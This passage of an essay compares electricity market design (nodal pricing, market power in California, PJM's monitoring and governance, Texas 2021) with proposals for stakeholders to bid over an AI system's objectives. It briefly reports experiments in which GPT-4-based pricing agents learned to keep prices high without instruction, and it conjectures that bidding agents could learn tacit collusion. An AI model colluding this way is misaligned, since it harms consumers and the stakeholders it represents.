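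Bidders may also know things that would improve the answer. Soumalias and colleagues describe later work by Dirk Bergemann and others in which bidders report information as well as preferences. This would help the hospital network, because a clinician may object to an answer for a medical reason that the patients would accept if they knew it.

Novikov's November 2026 survey still uses the token auction to represent research on letting bids shape text. The survey's other two lines of research are language models as market participants, which have learned to keep prices high without being told to collude, and social choice for alignment. The 2025 and 2026 work most directly relevant to AI objectives is in social choice and concerns training.

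### Payments for honest reports in training

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers a developer who trains one model for several groups. Each group reports a reward model that scores possible answers, and this report is in effect its bid on how the shared model should behave. The developer then trains the shared model to maximise the weighted total of the groups' scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

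Without payments, honest reporting is usually not a group's best strategy. A group can make the trained model produce its favourite answers more often by understating how much it likes some others. In the hospital example, with the same formula as MOSAIC and τ equal to 1, an insurer that claimed a loss of 10 instead of 8 would cut the share of answers under X from 73% to 27%. The proof requires a condition on the groups' preferences and the training penalty, which the paper argues will very likely hold.

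The proposed remedy is VCG-type payments. They have the same weakness as VCG in advertising, because training only approximates the best model, and the guarantee of honest bidding is only as good as that approximation. A developer would also have to bill patients' groups and regulators.

### Honest feedback without payments

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) regard payments as often impractical and ask what developers can achieve without them. In their model, several people compare pairs of answers, and each wants the trained system to follow their own preferences. They show that two recent training methods designed for people who disagree are not strategyproof. For one method, they give an example in which a single dishonest person makes the trained system almost arbitrarily bad. That person exaggerates a preference about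 a feature of the answers that nobody really cares about, and so gains influence over everything else.

They also prove that strategyproofness can be very expensive:

$$\frac{\text{welfare under any strategyproof method}}{\text{best possible welfare}} \le \frac{1}{k} \quad \text{in the worst case}$$

A strategyproof training method can guarantee at most a quarter of the best possible welfare with four people, and at most 1% with 100 people, however many comparisons they make. The proof turns each training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person, whom everyone else may disagree with, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless.

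Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding an assumption. Their method estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the system that does best under a cautious reading of those medians. The most a person can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons that person makes, so making four times as many comparisons roughly halves it. Under further restrictions, the trained system also approaches the best possible one as people and comparisons are added. But each time the number of people doubles, each person may have to make four times as many comparisons to keep the bound on the system's errors from growing.

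The added assumption is that the developer can set each feature to any level independently of the others. This is hard to accept for an AI system's objective, because objectives are mostly about trade-offs. Stakeholders would have much less to disagree about if the medical assistant could be as informative as anyone liked without becoming less careful.

Like the median choice of nurse-review hours, this method ignores how strongly people feel. If the three representatives give a feature weights of +6, +3 and −8, the median is +3, and it would still be +3 if the insurer's weight were −80 instead of −8.

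### Judging a model by its impact on people

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, recast the problem in a form that looks much more like market clearing. They describe each answer by a list of features. A model's *impact*, ψ, records how much of each feature its choices deliver, on average over the questions it will face, compared with choosing answers by coin toss. Each person *n* has a weight for each feature, and the list of these weights is θ. A person's welfare is the sum of the impacts, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. The best model solves

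$$\max_{\psi \in \Psi} \; \sum_n w_n\, \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

where Ψ is the set of impacts that models can achieve or come arbitrarily close to, and *w* is how much each person counts. This is a linear optimisation problem, like the clearing problem for the two-node grid. Wojtowicz and colleagues themselves compare ψ to quantities delivered and θ to marginal valuations.

Two kinds of rule are provably strategyproof in this setting. In *voting by issues*, people vote on each question the system will face, and more votes for an answer never make that answer less likely. In a *random dictatorship*, the system follows one person chosen by lottery. A developer can skip the lottery, because a single model can match the lottery's average effect, exactly or as closely as desired, by varying its answers. Other strategyproof rules may exist, since describing them all is a long-standing open problem.

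If the hospital network gave each of its three representatives an equal chance of deciding, the assistant would follow X two thirds of the time. The insurer could not change this by exaggerating, because the lottery depends only on which side it prefers. But the lottery would achieve only a third of the available gain over a coin toss. If the insurer really stood to lose 80, the lottery would be worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to such losses when a few people care strongly and most people care slightly the other way.

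Real preferences were less extreme. The paper estimated people's weights from four existing sets of choices and calculated how much welfare an equal lottery would lose compared with the best model.

| What people chose between | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Patients who needed a kidney | 15.7% |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% |
| Groups of characters in trolley problems | 41.8% |

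The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. The choices between language models' answers, made by 2,387 people, are the closest match to the medical assistant case. Losing a quarter of the possible welfare in exchange for honesty is a substantial loss, but it is far from the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues describe.

These percentages depend on how the researchers measured strength of feeling, which they inferred from consistency. A person who reliably chose the same kind of answer counted as caring more than someone who wavered, so a decisive person with little at stake could outweigh a hesitant patient with a lot at stake. The researchers also assumed people chose honestly, so their calculations measure what is lost by using the rule but not how much people would lie under another one.

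The same framework helps explain when ordinary training on human feedback is open to manipulation. If people always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, training on their pooled choices amounts to voting by issues and is strategyproof. If people sometimes choose the answer they like less when the difference is small, the frequency of their choices reveals how much they care, which is the information that makes bids attractive. It also lets each person gain by acting more certain than they are, and the more they exaggerate, the more they gain.

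### A shadow price on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues also add constraints that resemble line limits. For example, a developer could require that nobody's welfare fall below a floor. If the floor binds for person *n*, it has a multiplier η, and the best model is the one that would result from raising that person's weight from *w* to *w* + η. The multiplier is a shadow price: the total welfare lost by raising the floor by one unit.

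In the hospital example, always following X leaves the insurer 4 worse off than a coin toss, and the group as a whole 0.5 better off. If the network limits the insurer's loss to 2, the assistant can follow X at most 75% of the time, and the group's gain falls to 0.25. The shadow price is 0.125, because each unit of protection for the insurer reduces the group's gain by an eighth of a unit. This is probably the closest existing research comes to a grid-style price on a constraint in an AI system's objective.

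Of the 2,387 people who compared language models' answers, some fared worse under the model that maximised total welfare than under a coin toss. The floors limited their losses, but protecting a small number of people lowered average welfare. The proofs of strategyproofness cover the voting rules but not the floors, and people whose preferences count for more if they appear badly harmed have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

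### What advertisers' bids can show about citizens' values

The advertising auctions are good evidence that the computation is feasible. By generating a few extra answers, a platform can add up several parties' valuations, choose text accordingly and calculate payments. The auctions are much weaker evidence about how people would bid, because no person or company bid in any of the tests. Dütting and colleagues varied the bids by hand, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues assigned bids of 2 and 3 in their main scenario. In MOSAIC's tests, an advertiser's reward for an answer was how much more likely a language model was to give that answer when instructed to advertise the company.

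Advertisers would probably bid fairly sensibly. A mention is worth roughly the profit it brings, and a company can check its estimate against sales and adjust its next bid. A patient who is asked how much it is worth to hear about every reasonable treatment has no sales figures to check, and may be asked only once. The payment rules remove reasons to lie about a value the bidder already knows, but they do not help the bidder work out that value.

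The advertising designs also leave out most of the people affected. The reference model or the relevance scores represent the user's interests, and the platform decides how much weight those interests get. A platform that keeps the payments may be tempted to give advertisers more influence than users would choose. Soumalias and colleagues suggest that MOSAIC could be used wherever it is reasonable to charge participants, but a hospital might not think it reasonable to charge patients for influence over medical advice.

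Some stakeholders do resemble advertisers. The insurer's loss under setting X is largely treatment costs, which its staff can estimate from past claims. The patients' gain includes reassurance and a chance at a better treatment, which are much harder to value in money. An auction between them might therefore measure the insurer's stake accurately but the patients' badly, even if both reported honestly.

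## Market power and how grid markets restrain it

A payment rule can discourage bidders from lying, but it does little to restrain a bidder the market cannot do without. Premise 3 requires that no bidder or group of bidders acting together can distort the result for profit. A participant that can profit by moving the price has *market power*. The clearest example is a *pivotal supplier*, a seller without whom the operator cannot meet demand.

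In the two-node example, customers at B need 200 MW and the line brings 100 MW. Suppose again that one company owns all the generators at B, this time with no rival. The operator must buy the other 100 MW from that company at whatever price it names, because the customers at B never stated a price at which they would rather go without. Only a cap on offers limits the price. If the cap is $1,000 per megawatt-hour, one hour looks like this:

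| Node B | Company offers at cost ($50) | Company offers at the cap ($1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Company receives | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Company's cost | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Congestion rent | $3,000 | $98,000 |

The same plants run in both cases, so the extra $190,000 is purely a transfer. Half goes to the company and half to the holders of the line's congestion rights, who may include some of the customers.

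A small rival does not solve the problem. Suppose another company at B can produce 60 MW at $200. The first company is still pivotal for the last 40 MW. It could undercut the rival and earn about $15,000, but it earns $38,000 by offering at $1,000 and selling only 40 MW. This also wastes resources, because the power at B costs $14,000 to produce instead of $5,000.

Market share is a poor guide to this kind of power. If demand reaches 99.5% of what the available plants can produce, a company with 1% of the capacity is pivotal. When demand is low, as on a mild spring night, the same company may have no influence.

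### The California crisis

California's restructured market opened in 1998, and in the summer of 2000 its wholesale prices soared. Retail prices were largely frozen, so the utilities had to buy power for much more than their customers paid for it. One eventually declared bankruptcy and another threatened to. People disagreed about whether to blame fuel costs, a shortage of power plants or the sellers.

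Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, tried to separate these causes. They calculated what the price would have been if every company had run each plant whenever the price exceeded the plant's cost of producing one more unit of electricity. They could estimate those costs accurately because California's plants had once belonged to regulated monopolies, and detailed technical data on each generator had survived. They then compared this competitive benchmark with what buyers paid.

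Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. The increase divides as follows:

| Cause | Share of the increase | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Higher production costs | 21% | $1.5 billion |
| Higher competitive rents | 20% | $1.4 billion |
| Market power | 59% | $4.1 billion |

Competitive rents are the profits that cheap plants earn even in a perfectly competitive market, because a more expensive plant sets the price. Even without market power, spending would have tripled between the summers of 1998 and 2000 as inputs became more expensive, so the sellers' defenders were partly right. But market power accounted for half of all spending in the summer of 2000, up from a quarter two summers earlier.

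The method attributes every departure from the benchmark to market power, even those caused by confusion or bad judgement among sellers or market officials. Borenstein and colleagues accept this, but they note that prices stayed close to the benchmark for long periods, which a permanent flaw in how the market worked would not explain. Where data were doubtful, they also chose the interpretation that gave the lower estimate. All three economists had helped to govern or monitor California's markets, so they knew the system well but were not outsiders to the dispute. Monitoring committees existed during the crisis but did not prevent it.

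Traders also exploited the market's rules. Chao, Oren and colleagues describe the "DEC game" in *Interface between Engineering and Market Operations in Restructured Electricity Systems*. California priced congestion between large zones but not within them, so a trader could overbook a line inside a zone without paying for the congestion, then collect a payment the next day for relieving it. The paper also mentions "megawatt laundering", in which sellers sent power out of the state and brought it back disguised as imports, and "phantom schedules", bookings with no real delivery behind them. In 2003, staff at FERC, the federal regulator, concluded that several such schemes had broken the market's rules against gaming, and FERC revoked the right of Enron, the best-known culprit, to sell power at market prices.

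Buyers also bid strategically. California's utilities greatly understated their needs in the day-ahead market. *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, by Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, concludes that one buyer was trying to push the price down, which is market power exercised by a buyer rather than a seller.

Charging for congestion on every line prevents the DEC game, as Chao and colleagues point out, and California later did roughly that by moving to nodal prices. But nodal prices don't restrain a pivotal supplier, as the two-node example shows, since every node there already has its own price.

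### How operators limit what a seller can charge

American operators therefore check the offers they receive. PJM, whose grid serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., tests for local market power whenever a transmission line at full capacity cuts an area off from cheaper supply.

It begins with the *three-pivotal-supplier test*. A seller *j* fails if the operator could not meet demand after removing that seller and the two largest others:

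$$\frac{S_{total} - S_1 - S_2 - S_j}{D} \le 1$$

*S* is the capacity that can serve the area and *D* is the amount needed. Suppose four companies at B each own 75 MW, and the operator needs 100 MW from them. The operator could lose any two and still have 150 MW. Without any three, it would have only 75 MW, so all four fail the test. With six companies of 50 MW each, 150 MW would remain without any three, so all six would pass.

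The test is strict because a few sellers may be able to keep prices high together without any agreement. Besides the daily contact between sellers, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak point to their similar plants and costs, which make it easier to coordinate. (They did not investigate whether California's sellers had colluded.)

Failing the test is not an offence. PJM next asks whether the seller's offer exceeds the competitive level and whether it would raise the market price. If both are true, the rules call for PJM to replace the offer with an estimate of the seller's cost. For a gas plant, that is mostly arithmetic:

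$$\text{cost per MWh} = \text{fuel per MWh} \times \text{fuel price} + \text{other running costs}$$

A plant that burns 8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour, at $6 per MMBtu, spends $48 on fuel. Other running costs of $2 bring the total to $50. PJM's rules let sellers add 10%, so the company at B could offer at $55. Its customers would pay $11,000 for the hour instead of $200,000.

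A seller may not offer above $1,000 unless its documented costs are higher, even where nobody has failed a test. Operators also sometimes abandon bidding where competition is too weak. Chao and colleagues describe contracts that repay a plant's running costs when a city depends on it. They also describe a Texas rule under which the operator relied on the market to relieve an overloaded line only if at least three independent plants could help and none was pivotal.

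An independent *market monitor* watches the market. PJM's monitor is a company called Monitoring Analytics. According to its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the company is independent of the market's participants and of PJM's managers and board, and answers to FERC. It looks for market power, manipulation and flaws in the rules, but only FERC can enforce the rules.

The monitor can also ask for records of fuel purchases. After a winter storm in January 2026, it requested the times, prices, volumes and suppliers of gas purchases for every plant that had run on gas during an eight-day period. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), 86 participants responded with records of 84.8 million MMBtu of purchases, enough to run more than 50,000 MW of gas plants for the whole period.

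### What PJM's monitor finds

Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) concludes that the energy market's results for 2025 were competitive, but the details are less reassuring.

| Measure for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Days when three sellers were jointly pivotal in the day-ahead market as a whole | 95.3% (49.5% in 2024) |
| Share of plants' running hours with capped offers, real-time market | 1.5% |
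| Net effect of mark-ups on the average real-time price of $50.73 | −$0.16 |
| Days when one of those jointly pivotal sellers set a real-time price with a mark-up above $100 | 156 (88 in 2024) |
| Largest mark-up by a plant that set the real-time price | More than $900 |

A mark-up is the difference between a seller's offer and its estimated cost. The average mark-up is close to zero because many sellers offer below their official cost estimates, which include items that do not vary with output. In 2025, negative mark-ups lowered the average price by $3.72 and positive ones raised it by $3.56. In the first half of 2026, the figures were $5.55 and $6.02. So despite the low average mark-up, a good deal of pricing is well above cost, some of it by sellers with market power.

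The increase from 49.5% to 95.3% came from higher demand, with peaks above 130,000 MW on more days. The usual measure of concentration, which is based only on market shares, did not show this change. It still indicated a market equivalent to one with about 14 equal competitors, which FERC's standards class as unconcentrated.

Sellers that failed the test could have raised prices together, but most apparently did not. PJM's rule for replacing offers covers only local market power, so it does not apply when sellers are pivotal in the market as a whole. Even locally, the rule does not always prevent mark-ups. In 2025, the plant setting the price had local market power 16% of the time, and in about a sixth of those cases it still charged more than its estimated cost. One reason is that PJM does not automatically use the cost-based offer when a seller fails. It compares the seller's offers and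 picks the one that appears cheapest overall, so a seller can combine a discount at low output with a large mark-up at high output.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (November 2026) reached the same favourable verdict on the energy market for the first nine months of 2026. That verdict seems fair for the average hour. The record as a whole suggests that a bidding market can work tolerably well despite a lot of market power, provided someone can compare bids with costs.

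### A valuation has no fuel bill

Some of these defences would work for AI objectives. The hospital network could easily run a version of the pivotal test by clearing its auction again with each group removed in turn. In the choice between settings X and Y (+6 for patients, +3 for clinicians and −8 for the insurer), the test would flag both patients and clinicians.

Responding to a failed test is harder for the network than for PJM. An honest gas plant that fails PJM's test loses little, because PJM still pays it at least its estimated cost. The network has no estimate to substitute for the patients' bid. It could shrink or discard the bid, but then an honest group would lose its say merely because opinion was closely divided.

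The missing estimate matters even with pivot payments, because the patients and clinicians can still gain by exaggerating together. An auditor could check the insurer's figure against its past claims, but would have no records to confirm that hearing about every reasonable treatment is worth 6 to the patients rather than 8.

Auditing only what can be checked would also bias the result. The insurer would have to report its true figure, while groups with less measurable interests could inflate theirs. That favours patients in this example, but a drug company's supporters could also avoid an audit by describing their interest as a moral conviction.

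Grid markets offer no solution to this, because their checks on energy offers apply to sellers. No operator examines whether a buyer who bids $40 values the power at $40. Nearly all stakeholders who bid over an AI system's behaviour are in the buyer's position.

Health economists estimate what treatments and information are worth to patients from surveys and the choices people make. An operator could use these estimates to catch absurd claims, such as a bid a hundred times the typical figure. But an operator that routinely replaced bids with official estimates would be setting the objective from those estimates and would hardly need the bids.

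The damage from inflated bids would also be hard to measure afterwards. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak could attribute 59% of California's cost increase to market power because they knew what the electricity had cost to produce. A researcher who suspected that inflated bids had shaped an assistant's default settings would have no equivalent benchmark.

### Front groups and false names

PJM groups power plants by owner when it applies its test, so a company cannot pass by spreading its plants among subsidiaries. Interest groups are harder to sort. Suppose a drug company expects to sell more under setting X. It could bid openly, or it could pay for a patients' group to hire staff, recruit members and bid more confidently. The group's members may sincerely want X, so it is unclear whether the operator should count the company and the group as one bidder or two. Funding is also much harder to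 trace than ownership. If bids are in money, rich bidders can also outbid everyone else.

A bidder can also invent supporters, as the patients' group did by registering twice. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. Power plants are hard to fake because each has a location, a grid connection and a meter. PJM also accepts purely financial bids, with no plant or customer behind them, but Chao and colleagues explain that traders must label these bids and that PJM can reject any that would endanger the grid. Bids over an AI system's behaviour would all lack physical backing, as these financial bids do.

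False names are especially profitable under rules meant to restrain powerful bidders. In quadratic voting, for example, *v* votes cost *v*² units, so each extra vote costs more than the last. Someone who splits the votes equally among *n* names pays only

$$n \times \left(\frac{v}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{v^2}{n}$$

A hundred votes cost 10,000 units if a person casts them all under one name, but only 100 units if the person casts one vote under each of a hundred names. A limit on each person's influence has the same weakness, because someone with ten names gets ten times the limit.

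### Bidding agents that learn to keep prices high

Few patients would want to bid every time a hospital revised its assistant, so they might let software bid for them, as households did on the Olympic Peninsula. Software that learns from experience may come to exploit the market without anyone intending it to.

The best-known evidence comes from sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, though they had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, as cartel members do to deter cheating, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

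The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made the result look to be of little practical importance. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with agents built on GPT-4. These agents reached high prices within a few hundred rounds, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. There is little reason to expect today's more capable agents to be worse at this.

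Both experiments involved sellers, who all gain from a high price. The patients' agent and the insurer's agent have opposing goals, so they have less to gain from cooperating. The danger is greater among allies, such as the patients' and clinicians' agents. Over repeated auctions, these agents could learn that both do better when both exaggerate, much as if the two groups had agreed to collude, without either group knowing. Researchers do not seem to have tested this for shared settings, so it remains a fairly natural conjecture.

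It would also be hard to punish, because competition law mostly prohibits agreements and here there would be none. PJM does not need to prove that sellers conspired, because it limits the offers of those that could raise prices together. But it can do this only because it has a cost estimate to use in place of the offer.

### Caps, identity checks and audits

A defender of the proposal could reply that all voting and lobbying systems face these problems, and that the operator could adopt ordinary protections.

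The simplest restraint is a cap on influence. PJM's $1,000 cap does little harm to honest sellers because it is far above most plants' costs, and a plant with higher costs can document them and bid above the cap. A cap on stakeholders' bids has no such exception. Suppose the network limits every group to 5 in either direction. With the original values, the bids become +5, +3 and −5, and X still wins, correctly. If the insurer's true loss were 15, Y would be better by 6, but the capped bids would be the same and X would still win. A lower cap protects better against exaggeration but discards more information about how much people care, which the bids were meant to capture.

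Identity checks are more promising, at least for a hospital. The network already has records of its patients and could give each one a single account. A company with a worldwide chatbot would find this much harder, because many of the people affected by the chatbot's answers have never used it. Some people would also refuse to put their name to a view on how an assistant should discuss abortion or addiction. And identity checks stop only invented people, so a real patient who bids as a drug company suggests would still pass.

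Even where auditors cannot verify what bidders value, they could require groups to disclose their funding, look for accounts that always bid alike, and check whether supposedly separate bidders use the same software. These checks would probably catch crude manipulation, but they would often fail to distinguish a coordinated campaign from a large number of people who agree.

The operator also needs auditing. When PJM cannot keep a line within its limit, an administrative penalty of $2,000 per megawatt-hour can set the line's shadow price. Monitoring Analytics reports that PJM often triggers the penalty by entering a limit about 5% below the line's real one, and it considers about 94% of these penalties mistakes. In the first half of 2026, they contributed $14.75 to an average price of $72.54 per megawatt-hour, more than twice as much as sellers' positive mark-ups. PJM sells no power of its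 own, so a developer that ran the auction for its own product would have more to gain from adjusting a limit, and fewer people would probably be able to notice.

An outside monitor for AI objectives could therefore be useful even if it had no way to check valuations, because it could check the operator's limits, calculations and choice of settings. It would also need someone willing to act on its findings. Since 2015, Monitoring Analytics has recommended that PJM always use cost-based offers for sellers that fail the test. It has marked the recommendation as high priority, but PJM has not adopted it.

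## Whether grid markets have been accepted as legitimate

PJM's monitor can recommend rule changes but cannot make them, so another body must have that authority. Premise 4 requires the people affected to accept that body as legitimate, meaning they agree that it has the right to decide even when a decision goes against them.

In 2026, PJM faced objections to its market results and its rule-makers at once. People who object to a result, such as a high price, may still trust the rule-makers to correct it, but even a low price might not satisfy people who object to the rule-makers themselves.

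### PJM's capacity auction and its price cap

Besides its energy markets, PJM runs a *capacity auction*, which pays suppliers to be available in a future year. Power plant owners and customers who promise to cut their demand when asked offer capacity at a price per megawatt-day. PJM itself draws the demand curve, based on the one-day-in-ten-years reliability standard. Every supplier it accepts in an area receives the same price, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

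The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the capacity available beyond forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Cleared supply times price | Reserve margin (target) | Price in PJM's simulation without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) | no cap in force |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | no cap in force |
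| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | $554.72 |

At $325, a household that draws 3 kilowatts when demand on the whole system peaks would pay about $335 a year for capacity if its utility bought everything at the auction price. At the 2024/25 price, it would have paid roughly a tenth of that. Many utilities own plants or have long-term contracts, so their customers pay less than these estimates. The jump in price raised rates by 20% or more at some utilities, according to Utility Dive.

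Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, then complained to FERC and in early 2025 reached a deal with PJM on a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175. FERC approved both limits for two auctions. In early 2026 PJM proposed extending them for two more years, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Members Committee*. All three auctions under the cap have cleared at the maximum price. The cap varies slightly from year to year because PJM adjusts it for the dependability of a reference plant.

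In its last two auctions, PJM bought less capacity than its own standard requires. The shortfall was 6,516 MW for 2027/28 and 6,831 MW for 2028/29, or about 4% of what it needed. PJM points out that this will not necessarily cause blackouts, but it does leave the grid with thinner reserves and more risk.

PJM also simulated the latest auction without the cap. The price rose to $554.72 in most areas and $776.69 in northern Illinois, and total payments rose by $13.3 billion for only 77 MW more capacity. On those figures the governors got their voters a very good deal, but PJM reused the offers that sellers had made with the cap in place and doesn't know what they would have offered without it. The auction also took place only about 23 months before the delivery year, too late for most companies to plan and build a new plant. If the cap discourages investment, as PJM warns it can, most of the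 damage would appear in later auctions.

Much of the anger is about who caused the increase. Consumers for Better Grid's *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026), citing PJM's market monitor, puts the cost that data centres added over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion. The monitor makes such estimates by calculating what an auction would have cost without the data centres' demand. The four auctions cost $63.6 billion in total, so data centres account for a little under half.

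A household that uses no more power than before therefore pays more because large new users have arrived. There is a good reason for the price to rise, as an economist would point out, because capacity has become scarcer and a single price signals this to everyone. But that does not explain why the household should bear the cost, and the auction has no mechanism for deciding who should.

The auction followed its rules throughout, yet elected officials overrode its price within a year of the first large increase. They had left it alone when prices were low, such as $28.92, but that is weak evidence that they considered it legitimate.

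### Texas and the $9,000 price

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas wells across Texas. The state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), cut power to millions of homes to prevent the whole grid from collapsing. Officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

During the blackouts, prices at times fell to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour. The clearing calculation stops counting customers as demand once the operator has disconnected them, so it understated the shortage. The state's Public Utility Commission considered this a mistake and ordered ERCOT to account for the disconnected customers. The price rose to $9,000, which was both the legal cap and the state's official value of lost load, and stayed there for more than three days.

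Texas's market monitor concluded that ERCOT had kept the price at $9,000 for about 32 hours after it stopped ordering blackouts. The monitor estimated the excess charges at $16 billion, although many companies were both buying and selling, so their net losses were smaller. The commission refused to recalculate the prices. Brazos Electric, a large cooperative, filed for bankruptcy with a bill of about $2 billion, and some households on plans that charged wholesale prices owed thousands of dollars for a few days of power.

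Luminant, a generating company that had to buy power during the storm, argued in court that the commission had no authority to impose the price. A state appeals court agreed in 2023, because Texas law required the commission to rely on competition as far as it could. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024 and upheld the orders. In a separate 2023 case, the same court ruled five to four that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most claims for damages.

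The courts settled who had the legal power to set the price, but not whether people would accept it. Lawmakers banned households from buying power on wholesale-price plans, and the commission lowered the price cap to $5,000. Texas kept its market but now shields most people from its emergency prices.

### Britain's refusal of zonal prices

Britain rejected locational prices without trying them. England, Scotland and Wales share a single wholesale price, although the lines from Scotland often cannot carry all the power its wind farms produce. When this happens, the grid operator pays wind farms in the north to produce less and gas plants in the south to produce more. From 2022 the government considered dividing the country into zones with their own prices, which would have made power cheaper in Scotland and more expensive in much of the south.

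Supporters, including the retailer Octopus Energy, argued that zones would save customers billions of pounds. Wind developers replied that uncertain future prices would raise the cost of borrowing for new projects, and other opponents called the idea a postcode lottery. In July 2025 the government decided to keep the national price and use transmission charges and planning to influence where companies build.

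The government was concerned about fairness, but also about investment and how long the change would take, and a careful economist could share the last two concerns. The government had evidence from California and Texas that setting prices for smaller areas lowers the cost of generation, but this did not decide the matter. American regulators made a similar choice on a smaller scale when they averaged buyers' prices over zones.

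### Christie's case against a single clearing price

Mark Christie, who served on FERC until 2025, questioned the pricing rule in a 2023 *Energy Law Journal* article, *It's Time to Reconsider Single-Clearing Price Mechanisms in U.S. Energy Markets*. He objected that every seller receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer, however little its own power costs. He also argued that these markets are administrative constructs. Officials decide how much to buy and on what terms, so in his view nobody can defend the resulting prices simply by saying that a market set them.

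The usual alternative to a single price is to pay each seller what it asked. Economists commonly reply that sellers would then raise their offers. *Uniform Pricing or Pay-as-Bid Pricing* (2001), by Kahn, Cramton and colleagues, made this argument during California's electricity crisis. Suppose three plants can each produce 100 MW, at costs of $20, $35 and $50 per megawatt-hour, and customers need 250 MW. Under a single price, everyone receives $50 per megawatt-hour and the bill is $12,500 an hour. Paying each plant its cost would reduce the bill to $8,000, but the owner of the $20 plant, knowing the new rule, would stop offering at $20. It would try to guess the highest offer the operator would accept and ask for slightly less.

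If all the owners guess well, the bill is still close to $12,500. If the owner of the cheapest plant guesses too high and asks for $55, the operator uses the other two plants fully and takes only 50 MW from the cheapest. Producing the same power then costs $1,500 more an hour. Paying sellers what they ask therefore saves customers much less than it appears to, and can waste fuel.

Economists add that the gap between a cheap plant's cost and the market price pays for building the plant, and that high prices attract new ones. This argument is weaker for PJM's capacity auction, because the 2028/29 auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, against a shortfall of 6,831 MW. If high prices cannot produce new plants in time, most of the money goes to existing plants. Defenders of the auction can blame the price cap, the shortened schedule and the long wait to connect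 new plants to the grid, but the results so far cannot show whether they are right.

The reply seems convincing for the energy market, but it is about efficiency, and Christie's complaint is partly about who ends up with the money.

### How PJM's members vote on the rules

PJM is a private organisation with hundreds of members, most of them companies that buy, sell or carry power. They vote in a Members Committee, which sorts them into five sectors. Companies that own power plants form one, and companies that own transmission lines form another. The rest are local distributors, end-use customers, and a mixed group called "other suppliers". Each sector's score is the share of its votes in favour, and a proposal passes if the five scores add up to more than 3.335, or about two thirds of the maximum:

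$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} \frac{\text{yes}_s}{\text{yes}_s + \text{no}_s} > 3.335$$

A proposal fails if two sectors vote unanimously against it, because the other three can contribute at most 3. Even if those three vote unanimously in favor, the proposal still fails if about 83% of each opposing sector votes no.

On 30 June 2026, for example, the members held an advisory vote on proposals to deal with the capacity shortage, including one from a group of distribution companies. A presentation on voting patterns (PJM, 2026) gives the count by sector. The scores below are calculated from that count and assume that one distributor abstained, as the reported total of 2.653 implies.

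| Sector | In favour | Yes and no votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| End-use customers | 9 | 17 | 0.53 |
| Other suppliers | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Electric distributors | 9 | 19 | 0.47 |
| Generation owners | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Total | 35 | 68 | 2.65 |

A transmission owner's vote counted for 0.1 here, and a distributor's for about half that. Only 79 of the 526 eligible members took part. No state had a vote, and Amazon was the only data centre company that did, although the region's residents and data centres have the most to gain or lose from a shortage.

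The turnout figures also imply that the sectors range in size from about 12 transmission owners to more than 300 other suppliers. If every member voted, the four smaller sectors could pass a proposal even though they make up only about 38% of the membership. Transmission owners and end-use customers, who together make up less than 9%, could block one.

Some consumers are represented by the 15 state consumer advocates, who vote in the end-use sector alongside large industrial companies and municipal authorities (Altenburg 2026, *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*). But the whole sector has at most a fifth of the total voting weight, however many people its members represent.

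### What researchers have found in the voting records

The RTO Governance Research Network, a group of academics who study grid operators, has analysed years of these votes. Its director, Seth Blumsack, summarised the findings for FERC in July 2026 in *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network*. He wrote that on the most contentious questions, generation and transmission owners tend to form one coalition, and distributors and end-use customers another.

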